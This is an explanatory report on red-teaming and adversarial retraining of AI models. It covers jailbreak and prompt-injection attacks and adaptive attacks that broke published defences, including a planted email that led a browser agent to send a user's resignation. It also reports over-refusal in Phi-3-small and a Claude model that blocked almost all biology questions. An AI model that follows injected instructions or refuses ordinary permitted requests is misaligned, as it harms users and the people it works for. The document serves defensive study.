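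The Phi-3 models' safety gains also came with unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a public test, Phi-3-small refused 97% of harmful prompts, compared with 82% for a version of Meta's Llama 3. But it also refused 26% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for the Llama model.

### What falling success rates cannot show

Testers get tired or bored and may use up their best ideas early, which would lower their success rate even if nobody had retrained the model. They can also become more skilful, which would hide a real improvement in the model. Redwood randomly assigned each contractor a detector for the day without revealing which one it was, so changes in the contractors should have affected all the detectors about equally. Dinan and colleagues and Meta both tested in successive rounds, so it is harder to separate the effects of retraining from changes in the testers.

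Pay can influence the results too. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group, with the term starting with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. This was a fast way to earn money, but training on hundreds of such attacks probably teaches a model little about other kinds. Ganguli and colleagues found that their main results held when they adjusted for very prolific workers and for differences in skill.

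A more serious problem is that the same kind of person usually supplies both the training attacks and the test attacks. Redwood's contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger detectors. When the researchers tried the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. Anthropic's staff likewise got offensive output by asking an RLHF model to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

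Changing the attacker also exposed toxic answers in Llama 2. Its 7-billion-parameter chat model gave none on a standard set of prompts. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated attacker designed to keep exploring new kinds of prompt found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from the same model.

Even when the testers are the same, success rates from different rounds may not be comparable, because new features give them new things to attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that testers asked for several tools at once, with one forbidden request among them, and that early versions of the model carried out every request. Llama 2 had no comparable training in tool use. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes red-team results as a picture of risk at a particular moment.

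Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to tell how dangerous an answer is. This was already a problem for Anthropic in 2022, when crowdworkers asked a model for instructions for making bombs and drugs, and the researchers could not be sure that the workers knew enough to judge the replies. If testers report fewer failures from a more capable model, they may be failing to recognise them.

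These experiments all date from 2019 to 2024, and more recent headline figures often measure something else. For example, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a benchmark, so it can't be used to determine how long a skilled person would need to break the model.

### The "security theater" objection

Feffer and Sinha argue that companies use "red-teaming" for such different activities that the term guarantees little. They studied six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often gave no details of their fixes and had no standard way to report whether the fixes worked. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. A company could therefore run a vague exercise, announce that it had red-teamed its model, and reassure regulators without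 making the model much safer.

Feffer and Sinha want companies to keep red-teaming. In every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose questions that a company should answer about each exercise, including what threat it covers, how much risk is acceptable, who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fix. The Redwood experiment would provide good answers to most of these. Microsoft's 75% figure would be less useful, because it is an average over the red team's own prompts and gives outsiders little idea of which threats remain.

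Ahmad and colleagues agree that red-teaming isn't a complete solution, and say that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. But they also give examples of findings that led to changes. Testers of DALL-E 2 used visual synonyms to get sexual images past its safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' own, then built automated tests it could rerun on later versions. These examples counter the complaint that findings lead nowhere, although they don't show outsiders how well a particular fix worked.

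Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues that repeated break-fix cycles should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, not to guarantee security. This standard is more useful than a guarantee because a company can measure progress towards it, for instance by publishing how many hours skilled testers need per successful attack before and after retraining. It is also demanding, since raising the time per successful attack from 13 minutes to 26 would hardly deter someone who expected to make thousands of dollars. Many attackers don't need even that long, because hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums.

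## Does retraining on discovered attacks stop evasion?

Retraining usually stops the exact attacks that a team trains on. It often also makes it harder to find variants, which are new inputs that exploit the same weakness. It is much less dependable against new kinds of attack, which exploit a weakness the team didn't know about. Automated attackers help researchers tell these outcomes apart because they can try thousands of inputs and can be aimed at old and new weaknesses separately.

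### Training on the worst input

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, with one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an input with the correct label y, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could send. L is the loss, which is high when the model gets the answer wrong. The inner step (max) searches S(x) for the version with the highest loss. The outer step (min) adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version. The search then repeats, because the changed model may have a different worst input.

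Suppose a simple spam filter rates a message from 0 to 1 on how much it mentions free offers (a), prizes (b) and ordinary business (c). It computes 2a + b − c and marks anything above 0 as spam. A message with a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1 scores 1.3. If the spammer can change each rating by up to 0.4, the most damaging change lowers a and b and raises c by the full 0.4. The score falls to −0.3, and the message gets through. The outer step then changes the weights so that this version also scores above 0, ideally without marking legitimate mail as spam.

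In this example, the signs of the weights show the spammer which way to move. In a neural network, the gradient does the same job. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the usual method for images, which repeats one small update many times:

x_(t+1) = Clip( x_t + α × sign(∇L) )

∇L shows which small changes to the input would raise the loss, α sets the size of each step, and Clip moves the result back into S(x) if it falls outside.

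Gradient search works well for pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, but less well for words, which can't. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. For chatbots, the inner step is therefore usually a search by another language model or by a person, and neither is certain to find the worst input. If the search misses a weakness, the outer step has no example of it to train on. Regular human red-teaming and retraining is a slow version of the same procedure, in which people carry out the inner step once per round.

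### Retraining until no new evasion appears

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this idea into an algorithm that works with almost any classifier. Their attacker does not try to cause the largest possible loss. A spammer wants a message to look legitimate while changing it as little as possible, so that it still does its job. If f(x′) is the filter's spam score for a rewritten message and c(x′, x) is the cost of changing x into x′, the spammer looks for the x′ that minimises

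f(x′) + c(x′, x).

If even the best rewrite would still go to junk, the spammer keeps the original. Call the spammer's choice O(β, x), where β stands for the filter's parameters. The filter's adversarial risk is then

R(β) = loss on legitimate messages + loss on O(β, x) for every spam message x + a penalty for complexity.

R is hard to minimise directly, because every change to β also changes what the spammer does. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by alternating between the two sides:

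1. Train the filter on the original data.
2. For each spam message in the original data, compute the spammer's best rewrite against the current filter.
3. Add any rewrites that are not already in the training data, with the label "spam".
4. Train the filter again on the enlarged data and return to step 2. Stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

When the algorithm stops, the final filter's adversarial risk is no higher than its loss on the enlarged training data, because that data contains the spammer's best rewrite of every original spam message against that filter. The training loss therefore includes every loss in the adversarial risk, plus the loss on older rewrites, which is never negative. For example, suppose each error counts as 1 and there is no complexity penalty. If the final filter misclassifies 12 items in the enlarged data, it makes at most 12 errors on the legitimate messages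 and the spammer's best rewrites combined.

This guarantee is narrower than "no new evasion" suggests. The spammer's best rewrite may be an old one that the filter still misclassifies, so the algorithm can stop with some attacks still working. If the final training loss is high, the bound is correct but useless. The bound also covers only rewrites of messages in the training data, so it does not guarantee how the filter will perform on next week's spam.

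The guarantee also depends on the algorithm's simulated attacker being at least as good as the real one. For many kinds of attack, computing the best rewrite is intractable, and a real spammer might find a better one than an approximate search does. Li and colleagues therefore run a simple search from many random starting points, which gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The team must also keep every added example at full weight, because rebalancing the data so that spam doesn't outnumber legitimate mail would break the proof. The algorithm is certain to stop only if the number of possible rewrites is finite, although in the experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

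Li and colleagues tested retraining as a defence, using Enron emails, images of handwritten digits and three kinds of classifier. Without retraining, the optimising attacker badly damaged the classifiers' performance, especially on email. With retraining, accuracy under attack stayed very high even when the attacker faced only a small penalty for making changes. In a further test, the retrained filter held up when the attacker's penalties differed from those the defender had assumed. The attacker was free to compute new rewrites, so these results show that retraining can block variants of discovered attacks. However, the attacks all came from the same general kind of search.

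Li and colleagues also tested the method against people. In an earlier experiment by Ke and two of the same researchers, participants rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and the researchers used machine learning to model how people did this. Li and colleagues used this model as the attacker in step 2, then tested the retrained filter on rewrites the participants had written. It caught significantly more of them than an ordinary filter did. People were also much weaker attackers than the optimising program, which suggests that automated tests can overstate the danger from human spammers.

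This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to hire red-teamers every week, but the evidence is limited. There were only ten original emails, and the synthetic attacker had learned from the same experiment that supplied the test. The participants had also rewritten the emails to get past the earlier filter, and had no chance to attack the retrained one.

### Go programs that kept losing

The board game Go is a good test of what happens when the attacker does get another chance. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attack.

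*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that people can easily learn to avoid.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker. Researchers then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47%.

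Tseng and colleagues then attacked versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this training. One newly trained attacker still exploited rings. Another won by inducing KataGo to give up two stones needlessly and then exploiting a rule against repeating positions. The developer added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training, but the researchers trained another ring attacker that beat the updated program in more than half of its games.

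They also ran something closer to the full loop. Over nine rounds, they fine-tuned KataGo against the latest attacker, then fine-tuned the attacker against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each newly trained defender won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. They then attacked the final program with the ninth attacker and with another they had trained separately.

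Win rates depend heavily on how far KataGo searches before each move. Researchers measure this in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, retrained on ring positions | Original attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
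| December 2023, with more retraining | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more retraining | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, retrained on both of these | Another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
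| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Retraining reliably blocked known attackers, but KataGo didn't learn the general idea that a person picks up from a few examples. The successful ring attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which are minor differences to a human player. The nine-round retraining program did help against the separately trained attacker, which rarely won once KataGo searched more deeply, but the ninth attacker still won often at sixteen times that depth.

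All nine attackers in the loop descended from the original one and exploited rings, so KataGo trained on many examples of one weakness and none of others. A company that rehires the same red team every quarter could have a similar problem. Because defending against any fixed attack took little computing, Tseng and colleagues think training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* adds that retraining raised the computing an attacker needed for each gain in win rate, so attacking KataGo might become impractical after much more retraining.

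### Chatbot defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found a similar pattern in language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Some attacks used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding those that scored well. Others used an evolutionary search that kept and modified the best attempts. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

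Three of the 12 defences train a model on examples of attacks. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time against one of these, MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded in every case the researchers tried against the other two, Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which defends against prompt injection.

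Their explanation is that these defences had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Research on image classifiers had already shown that such training fails once attackers adapt, and that meaningful robustness comes only from searching for new attacks during training, as the min-max formula requires. Even then, the model is robust only to the types of attack that the search can find.

Data Sentinel, another of the defences, shows how much that last condition matters. Its developers did train the detector with a min-max objective, but Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it in every case, using an injection that redefined the task instead of openly contradicting it. The search used in training had probably never explored that kind of injection.

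On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it doesn't mean that a typical red-teamer would do better than the search. But a defence tested only against automated attacks may still have weaknesses that people can find.

### Is this too harsh a test?

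Eykholt and colleagues think researchers judge defences by an unreasonable standard. Researchers typically give the attacker unlimited queries and detailed knowledge of the model, then expect the model to withstand every attack on its own. Deployed models are part of larger systems, with passwords, logs and people who investigate odd behaviour.

Their main example is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of the detection model. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes the attacker knows of about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 times staff opened records in a week. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone with the access the attack requires could probably bypass the detector altogether.

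The objection is partly valid for the experiments above. Nasr and colleagues say they tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how hard it was to break. Tseng and colleagues could query KataGo without limit and used hundreds of days of GPU time on some attackers. A provider that limits queries and watches for suspicious ones might stop such an attacker before it learned enough to succeed.

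This argument is less persuasive for prompt injection, where attacks can be cheap. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that developing a highly successful injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. The attacks took hundreds or thousands of queries, which a provider might notice, but an attacker could spread them across many accounts. Monitoring is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks in practice, but it can't show that retraining has fixed the model.

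### Hardening Gemini against prompt injection

Google used the results of its attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers first created varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email and has access to invented private information. Automated attackers then planted instructions in material the assistant would read, and the researchers kept those that made it leak the information. To get an example of the right behaviour for each one, they added an explicit warning to the model's prompt, collected the answers in which the attack failed, and used another model to check that each answer carried out the user's original request. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

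To test whether the retraining worked, the researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved tools absent from the training examples. The researchers say that if they had stopped there, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more robust than it is.

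The attackers then developed new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share that stole a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
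| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After retraining, the attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between methods. Beam Search, which produces strings of unlikely text, almost stopped working. TAP and Actor Critic, which write in ordinary language, remained effective. TAP was nearly as successful against the calendar tool as it had been before retraining.

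These were all new variants produced by methods that Google had also used to generate training data. The researchers say that training may give some protection against unknown methods, but nobody can tell how much, so they recommend combining it with other defences. Adding the same explicit warning to the prompt during use cut TAP's success rate against the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it seems to have provided most of the protection in this case.

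### OpenAI's continuous attacker

OpenAI has moved the search for attacks closer to the training process. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the model can try it in a simulator and read how the agent reasoned about it. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see that reasoning. In one demonstration, the model planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

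OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that this model finds, and it can put techniques used by real attackers through the same process. The company reported that the attacking model found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, but it did not publish success rates before and after retraining.

It has published more about GPT-Red, the automated red-teamer that followed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack that stayed within the rules of the scenario, and the defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their task. As the defenders learned to block one strategy, GPT-Red had to find another.

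In smaller experiments, the researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the attacker did not learn. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were the most robust on tests held back from training, which supports what Nasr and colleagues say about searching during training. An attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the Go attackers did with rings. Facing many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker more versatile.

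OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its figures can be sorted by how new the attack was to the model:

- **Known attacks.** An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct prompt injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%.
- **Variants.** GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of its indirect ones, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported.
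- **Less familiar attacks.** Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

The last result is the most relevant to new kinds of attack, although GPT-Red generated these attacks too. They were deliberately difficult, so they don't represent an average attacker's attempts, but in the worst case almost half of them succeeded.

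By September 2026, resistance to indirect injections had risen again, from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If an attacker sent 50 injections and each had the same independent chance of working, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 85% at the old rate and about 10% at the new one. TechRepublic notes that the odds of a real breach also depend on what the agent has permission to do and on safeguards outside the model.

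An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran 1,810 selected injections from its 2026 competitions on both models. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the chance per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. The two tests differ in several ways, but a model trained against the company's own attacker would be expected to improve more against that attacker. Gray Swan's attacks came from earlier competitions, so they were not specially designed to beat Astra.

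OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks using attackers it had kept out of training, which it describes as quite different from the ones it trained on. These attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is more direct evidence that training can help against unfamiliar attackers, though all the attackers tested came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

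Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that such training seems to make attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, and points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 without a success would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 0.05%, but that limit wouldn't apply to a different kind of attempt.

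### What does the extra robustness cost?

Retraining does not always cause side effects like Phi-3-small's unnecessary refusals or the false alarms from Dinan and colleagues' detector. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the retrained classifiers were never significantly less accurate when no attacker was present, and some were more accurate.

Google also disputes the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. Other researchers had found small but noticeable losses in language models, but Google reported none for Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. That is reassuring about the finished model, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored without the training. The explicit warning not to reveal private information, which worked so well against TAP, has a clearer drawback because it could also stop an assistant from sending a passport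 number to a travel agent at the user's request.

OpenAI's training discourages models from simply refusing, because a defending model must complete the user's task as well as resist the attack. The company says the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so its robustness training may not account for all of the improvement.

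Computing power is a more certain expense. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. OpenAI used roughly as much to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, so most developers could not afford this version of the defence.

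## How quickly do defences go stale, and how often must they be retrained?

A defence can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its inputs drift. Drift can increase both a detector's misses and its false alarms. A spam filter misses more spam when spammers adopt new tricks, and it may junk more legitimate mail when that mail changes. For example, a filter that has learned to recognise parcel scams will receive many more genuine delivery notices in December.

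Here x is an input and y is its correct label. Drift changes how common each kind of input is, p(x), and the share of inputs that are attacks, p(y). Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. A scam from March is still a scam in December, so a team can keep its old training examples and add new ones.

When harmless traffic drifts, a team can sometimes reset the detector's threshold instead of retraining. Teams set this threshold by testing the detector on harmless prompts, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold can give a different false positive rate once harmless traffic changes. It also notes that the curated prompt sets used for this testing can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot. Resetting the threshold requires only a fresh sample of harmless prompts. But a threshold that blocks fewer harmless prompts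 also lets more attacks through, so if the attacks have drifted too, the team will probably have to retrain.

### Why detectors can keep up

Piet and colleagues' detector is a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to train on a single processor. It answers one yes-or-no question, so its developers can test a new version by counting false positives and false negatives. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can build a new version of one of its classifiers in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it may take days.

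Updating a large chatbot to block one jailbreak is a much bigger job than updating a detector. The change could affect anything else the chatbot does, as with Llama 2's rhymes, so the company has far more to retest. Companies still sometimes retrain the main model after discovering an attack, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser agent.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most direct measurement of drift in jailbreaks comes from Piet and colleagues' dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

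Most of the other 3,000 dates are simulated. The website JailbreakChat let users vote on jailbreak templates, and archived copies show how the votes changed. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. About half the draws imitated novices, who favour templates with the most votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. They then added a harmful request to each template.

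They trained a detector on the first month of data, with human labels, and compared three ways of running it for the rest of the period:

| After the first month | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, with human labels on every prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, with self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

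At the stricter setting, the detector that was never retrained would miss 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, while either retrained detector would miss 3. The gap widened over time, and in the last month the never-retrained detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks.

Self-labels did as well as human ones, which is surprising because a detector trained on its own labels might be expected to repeat its mistakes. They worked because the drift was slow. Suppose parcel scams start to mention customs fees. The spam filter still recognises the parcel story and labels these messages as spam, so the next version learns to associate customs fees with spam. When the scammers later drop the parcel and mention only the fees, the new version catches messages that the original would have missed. But if a scam contains nothing familiar, the filter labels it legitimate, and retraining on that label teaches the next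 version to let it through.

### Where human labels made the difference

The self-labels were much less useful when the detector had a poor start. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one week of human-labelled data at the beginning, and varied how often they retrained. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a 0.3% false positive rate:

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
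|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

At a 0.3% false positive rate, monthly retraining on self-labels barely helped this detector, which caught 95.6% of jailbreaks with it and 95.5% without any retraining. At a 1% false positive rate, the same retraining reduced detection from 98.0% to 96.7%. The detector retrained monthly on human labels caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at the 0.3% rate.

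Detectors that used less compute also needed human labels. When the researchers used a model about a third of the size, weekly self-labels raised detection from 93.5% to only 94.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.7%. When they froze most of the original model and trained only its final layer, self-labels reduced detection from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%.

The researchers ran the main comparison ten times but each of these variations only once. Small differences, such as 95.5% versus 95.6%, are therefore meaningless, but the gaps of about four or five points between human labels and self-labels are probably real.

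Labelling every prompt by hand would have taken little time in this experiment. The dataset averages about 540 prompts a week, which one person could label in under five hours at 30 seconds each. At the same rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day would need more than 1,000 people working full time. Piet and colleagues call labelling everything completely infeasible in practice, and include it to show the best that retraining could do. Concentrating human labelling at the start takes less work. When the initial labelled data covered a month instead of a week, weekly retraining on self-labels caught 99.8% at the 0.3% setting, the same as with human labels.

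### Attacks that arrive all at once

The dataset makes the problem easier than it is in real life. Its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 templates, so the detector saw the same templates many times. Piet and colleagues included only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. An attacker who did adapt could look for a prompt unlike anything in the training data, which would be a sudden change instead of slow drift.

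The researchers tested something like this with GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically and that had not been used to build the dataset. The regularly retrained detector had excellent results on the main dataset, but it caught only 14% of the GCG attacks that drew harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones.

A second system, which the researchers call active monitoring, did better because it looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It works in four steps:

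1. An automated filter picks out prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system marks the prompt as a jailbreak.

This method caught 79% of the harmful GCG attacks and 51% of the harmful AutoDAN ones. It did worse than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, catching 95.9% of those that drew harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate. It acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to discovering attacks than to blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest that human analysts could use it to find new types of jailbreak, then add examples to the detector's training data.

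### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

When a new attack appears, defenders may have only a few examples of it to train on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *RAPID RESPONSE*, tried to generate more. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then to write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each strategy. They mixed the results with an equal number of harmless queries, fine-tuned a detector on them, and set its threshold so that the system refused no more of the harmless training queries than before.

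The researchers tested this on six attack strategies and three language models. After the detector had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%. For attacks that the researchers had deliberately altered, it fell by 93.6%.

The altered attacks were still variants of known strategies. One strategy hides a request in a code. Its training example used a Caesar cipher or computer character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Another strategy gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic, and its altered version also disguised the user's words. The second figure shows that the detector learned more than the wording of its examples, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle a seventh strategy.

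Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers repeated the original jailbreak to fill the training set, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. With 1,000 generated examples per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Some of the generated prompts were poor, including one that had lost most of its harmful content, but the detector still learned well from the full set.

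Defences need more updates to learn some attacks than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which tested another updatable detector, reports that the detector reached its best performance against attacks built on standard templates after only two rounds of updating. It needed more rounds for attacks encoded in Base64 or written in Zulu.

Rapid response also lets some attacks succeed before the defence is updated. Peng and colleagues say it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. It is more suitable when an attacker needs long-term access to the model, because the developer has time to intervene.

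### Rapid response in practice

Anthropic uses this method for the classifiers that stop its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its test was more realistic than the original one because it followed the order in which real people had attacked. The company split about 16,000 prompts from human red-teaming by date and generated training examples from the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more of some harmless material, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

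In 2025, Anthropic expected that it could often respond to a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, although an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. It also estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked on most dangerous questions would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. For example, if such a jailbreak appears every 50 days and the company takes 5 days to notice and block it, attackers have one available 10% of the time. If the response takes 10 days, they have one 20% of the time.

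A more public case came in June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around its cyber security safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Because the 99% figure covers only that technique, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variants.

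Retraining can also correct a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

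Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has automated more of the process, as Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Previously, staff found an attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new data and engineers retrained the detector. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. Now people confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work.

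Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself, and people took over when it could not. The automation moved people from labelling thousands of examples to deciding which failures deserve a response. Whether human judgement is better at that step is a separate question. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates that attackers can corrupt such a pipeline.

### The longer record in malware detection

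Security companies have dealt with drift in malware for much longer. *Trident* (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders patch software and update detectors, and attackers look for new weaknesses or modify old attacks. Malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. They are therefore adapting to the defence, which Piet and colleagues assumed jailbreakers do not do.

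The usual remedy is active learning, in which experts periodically label a small selection of new files and the team retrains the detector on them. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared this with retraining on the detector's own labels (self-labels) and with no retraining. They used 1.5 million Windows files with monthly updates and 212,500 Android apps with quarterly updates. The table shows the average share of malware caught at a 1% false positive rate. For self-labels and for 10% expert labels, it gives the best result each achieved among the methods tested.

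| Detector | No retraining | Self-labels only | Experts label 10% | Experts label everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, random forest | 56.6% | 52.3% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
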